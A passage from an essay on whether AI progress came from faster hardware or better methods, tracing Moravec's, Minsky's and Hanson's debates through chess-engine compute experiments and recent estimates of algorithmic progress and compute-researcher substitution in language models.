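He allowed that programmers could substitute compute for insight by copying the brain more closely. Simulating every neuron would take the most compute but the least insight, since programmers would need only a good model of a neuron and a wiring diagram. At the other extreme, he thought highly abstract programs might run on existing computers but might be too hard for people to find.

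Moravec expected robots to reach humanlike intelligence before reasoning programs did, because he thought those programs would continue to lack verbal common sense for decades. Industrial robots that could find their way around a building would need about a billion calculations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. Next would come household robots with the minds of lizards, then robots that learned from experience like mammals, and then robots that rehearsed their actions in advance like small primates. Only the generation after that would reason like people, using methods borrowed from conventional AI.

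His main evidence was that animals had evolved in this order, while no human-level intelligence had ever developed from conscious reasoning downward. But programs can draw on written knowledge, which was not available to evolution, so they may not have to develop in the same order.

### What language models learned from text

Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They acquired much everyday knowledge without handwritten facts or a robot body. Neither man had expected this approach to work.

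In 2000 Minsky discussed a proposal to gather common sense from the Web, and objected that people had never written most of it down because it seemed too obvious. In a story he gave as an example, Mary is invited to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. Readers understand that she is thinking about a birthday present, though the story mentions neither a birthday nor a present. In *The Emotion Machine* Minsky also considered very large neural networks and statistical systems. He expected them "to never develop much cleverness," because they store everything as numbers and could not represent what the numbers mean.

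But facts that people leave out still influence the words they choose. Lenat's staff relied on this when they read a sentence about a wet head and worked out what its writer took for granted. A language model can also benefit from this, since learning which things have heads and which have roofs will help it predict the next word.

Commonsense tests show how quickly this happened. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Rowan Zellers and colleagues gave models the beginning of a description of an everyday activity and asked them to pick the most plausible of four endings. A program had written the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that fooled other models. People chose correctly over 95% of the time. No model the researchers tested reached 48%, and guessing would score 25%. Four years later, OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4, leaving later models almost no room to improve.

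A multiple-choice score can hide odd gaps, however. Lenat and Marcus found in 2023 that ChatGPT could state that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. Such mistakes are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. Minsky's string is no longer a good test either, because he published the answer so many times that a model could repeat it.

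Minsky was right that programs needed an enormous amount of everyday knowledge and would become far more versatile once they had it. A single language model can now discuss both a chess game and a children's story. He was wrong about how to supply that knowledge. In his table, Minsky matched neural networks to problems with many small causes, and understanding ordinary language seems to be much more like that than he supposed. Trained networks may turn out to contain several kinds of representation, as he would have hoped, but nobody had to design them in advance.

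Moravec's forecast that verbal common sense would elude reasoning programs was correct for Cyc. But he was wrong about the order of events, because language models acquired verbal common sense from text before robots had advanced step by step from the intelligence of a guppy. The models did need a great deal of compute, as he would have expected.

### Robots and the rising water

Physical skill has come more slowly. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested language models with several ways of controlling robots. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled movement. Writing software for a robot is easier for them. In another test, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog. The model was at least ten times faster on every task that at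 least one human team had completed in an earlier trial.

Both men could find support in these results. A language model that directs a separate controller resembles the mind Minsky described, in which a higher-level part chooses among specialized methods. But the models struggled with the part of the job that Moravec considered hardest, and their factual knowledge did not make up for it.

In 1998 Moravec described human abilities as a landscape that advancing computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorization were the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. The water had just reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048 if it kept rising at the same rate.

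Much of this picture is still accurate in 2026. AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures, but general-purpose models still have trouble controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

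Moravec ranked social interaction among the hardest abilities for computers to match, but language models could hold a fluent conversation well before they could reliably control a humanoid. One likely reason is that people have written down an enormous number of conversations, while there is no comparable record of how it feels to pick up a cup. Minsky had complained in 2011 that robots were a slow way to gather experience. He said that the newest machine in a laboratory worked about three hours a day, and that a student might spend six weeks on an experiment that would take five minutes with a simulated robot.

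## The record of progress, from faster machines and from better methods

In 1976 Moravec wrote that computers had been improving tenfold every five years, so he had to explain why the extra power had helped AI so little. By 1998 he had a new explanation, that the extra power had never reached AI programs.

### The 1-MIPS decades

Moravec estimated that computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers. Funding then tightened and the number of researchers grew, so as electronics improved, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1970s a laboratory shared a PDP-10. By the mid-1980s a researcher could have a workstation of about the same speed for $10,000, and in 1990 a $1,000 home computer was as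 fast. Moravec mainly blamed a lack of money, but also the lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

Moravec somewhat overstated the standstill. By his 1976 estimate, users sharing a PDP-10 each got about a tenth of its power, so a personal workstation was a tenfold gain. But that is still very little compared with a hundred thousandfold.

After 1990 the computing power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read printed text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. According to Moravec, reading programs at 10 MIPS relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest programs learned entirely from examples.

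These programs had better methods as well as faster machines. Moravec thought the faster machines came first. He argued that a program that weighs many hypotheses has more settings than people can adjust by hand, and that having it learn them becomes worthwhile only when there is computing power to spare. But Wlodzislaw Duch, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, recalled that not much had come of Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second.

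### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could advance much faster by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. But if it was the fastest computer anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had a fast computer before 1990.

He also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because they thought progress there depended on speed. They had chosen problems they thought depended on knowledge, and they blamed their slow progress on the amount of knowledge someone had to encode. Better computers might not make those problems easier.

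Moravec replied that AI researchers could never afford a serious supercomputer, and that the unusual fast machines they did get were hard to use. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways to fit a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer ran at 20. He answered the second objection by saying that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

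Hanson asked whether the work of acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received 100 trillion operations a second overnight. That is his estimate of the human brain's computing power, so he was accepting that hardware equal to the brain would not produce AI immediately.

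A few days later he offered a simple model. A researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, and the computer starts at 100 MIPS. AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Twenty doublings make a millionfold increase, so researchers with one ordinary computer each will have enough power in year 20. Firing some researchers would pay for bigger machines for the rest.

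| Researchers | Power per researcher | Year with enough power for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Ordinary computer | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

Firing seven-eighths of the researchers would therefore save only three years. If their salaries also went on hardware, the remaining 125 would have 15 times the power each, but that would save only about one more year. The 125 would also have to make all the necessary discoveries in about a tenth as many person-years. Moravec doubted that ten people could do it, because discovery takes trial and error and luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets." So he thought AI could run short of ideas, but he expected them to come from many people experimenting.

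Hanson answered that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers would achieve with a given amount of compute. Without one, nobody could tell whether 125 people would keep up. He added that if extra workers never became less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

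### Chess

Chess was the main public exception to the decades when AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS, because companies such as IBM and Cray lent chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs rose from very poor play in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997. Moravec credited this rise to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could explore. More computing power clearly helped, but chess programmers already had a brute-force method that could use it, and McCarthy had denied that vision researchers had one.

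Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's power, 100 million MIPS. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on specialized chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess.

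The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain's power were 10 billion MIPS, the fraction would be one in 3,000, which might seem just as plausible. The result also depends on how good the chess program is, and programs have since become far more efficient.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how well a modern chess program would play on old computers. Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, played thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke imitated a slower machine by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 personal computer with a 486 processor. If 68 MIPS were also a thirtieth of Kasparov's brainpower, matching his whole brain would take only about 2,000 MIPS, twice what Moravec estimated for the retina alone.

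So a desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before a supercomputer did. The experiment assumed a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, though Hippke thought this made little difference. The result supports McCarthy's view that better programs can make up for weak machines. But 68 MIPS is about 70 times the speed of a PDP-10, and Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank on slower computers.

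The experiment also does not show that anyone could have written Stockfish 8 in 1994. Christiano raised this issue in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and Hippke found that a useful comparison takes at least 100 games. By Hippke's figures, a good 2021 processor examines about 11,500 times as many positions per second as a mid-1990s Pentium. A hundred one-minute games take less than two hours on the newer chip, but examining as many positions on the Pentium would take more than two years. Programmers could have tested with shallower searches, but they would have learned less about how a program plays when it looks far ahead.

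Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested an old program on a new computer. Between 2013 and 2021, processors of similar price became about eight times faster at running the chess engine Stockfish. In fast games, giving the 2013 version eight times the compute closed 30% to 50% of the gap in playing strength, depending on the rating list. Better methods therefore accounted for the other 50% to 70%. The old version needed 32 times the compute to catch up completely. The 2021 version judges positions with the help of a small neural network, which took compute to train, so some of the gain from better methods also came from faster machines.

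*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes a larger share of progress to computing power, between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Steady improvement in these fields needed exponential growth in computing power, which helps explain why a hundredfold increase can produce disappointing results.

### Measuring progress in language models

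For language models, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the savings in training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted standard collections of text. They fitted the results to a formula:

prediction error = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. They represented better methods by letting each unit of N and D count for more every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the fitted formula gives the rate at which methods reduced the compute needed.

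Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This would make methods about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while the computing power that developers used grew about a millionfold. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

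The rate is uncertain because developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time. No comparison in the data directly shows a 22,000-fold saving. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any moment. Anson Ho later wrote, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that a criticism of this assumption was potentially devastating because the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

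Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead ran experiments in which they removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times.

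The researchers then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extended the trend to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

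A developer who spent a 2023 budget on 2012 methods would get results that newer methods could match with 1/3,360 of the compute. But at the smallest budgets, all the new methods together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, which is less than a decade of hardware improvement. The Transformer was a very important idea, and most of its benefit appeared only because compute grew.

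Gundlach and colleagues also noted that a method that helps large models may look unimpressive on small ones, so a shortage of compute can keep researchers from recognizing a good idea. However, they extended the trend to about 100,000 times the compute used by the largest LSTMs in the experiments, so a small error in its slope would change the figure of 3,360 considerably.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, partly because it includes the training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

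| Estimate | Basis | Yearly reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

Image recognition has improved at a similar pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months.

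Epoch AI suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Developers now filter text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. This gives some support to Hanson's suggestion that knowledge could be a separate bottleneck, and Minsky had said for decades that programs needed more of it. But some of the savings in compute depend on compute used earlier. For example, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but it learned from the larger model, which had to be trained first.

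The balance also depends on the models considered. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that more training compute accounts for most of the progress in the strongest models. Better techniques matter more below that level, where they let developers match existing abilities with smaller, cheaper models.

### Estimating Hanson's formula

In 2025 two economists estimated a production function much like the one Hanson had wanted. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they could estimate the answer from how much more compute the companies used per employee:

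ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, companies can readily replace one input with the other. If it is near 0, they need both in fixed proportions, so adding only one achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. Their second version assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. This version gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers cannot make up for a shortage of compute.

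The data are too poor to choose between the two. The economists had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could distort σ badly if the true ratio changed over time.

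Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They use growth rates of about threefold a year for the efficiency of methods, for staff and for the compute available for experiments. Because all three grew together, it is hard to tell from history whether the people or the machines produced the better methods. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which is close to what Hanson asked Moravec in 1998.

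### Positions today

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use growing amounts of compute, especially search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. This is close to Moravec's view, but it also makes the choice of method important, because some methods use extra compute much better than others. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

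Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that human-level AI will need little hardware once someone finds the right method. His is the modern position closest to McCarthy's. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a middle position in November 2025. He said that scaling had driven progress for several years and that the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers.

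The bottleneck may also have changed over time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), recalled that progress around 2011 seemed limited mainly by algorithms. He was not sure then what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger, but after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, he knew exactly how he would use one. Moravec already had a use for more computing power in 1978, when he wanted his robot vehicle to take pictures more often.
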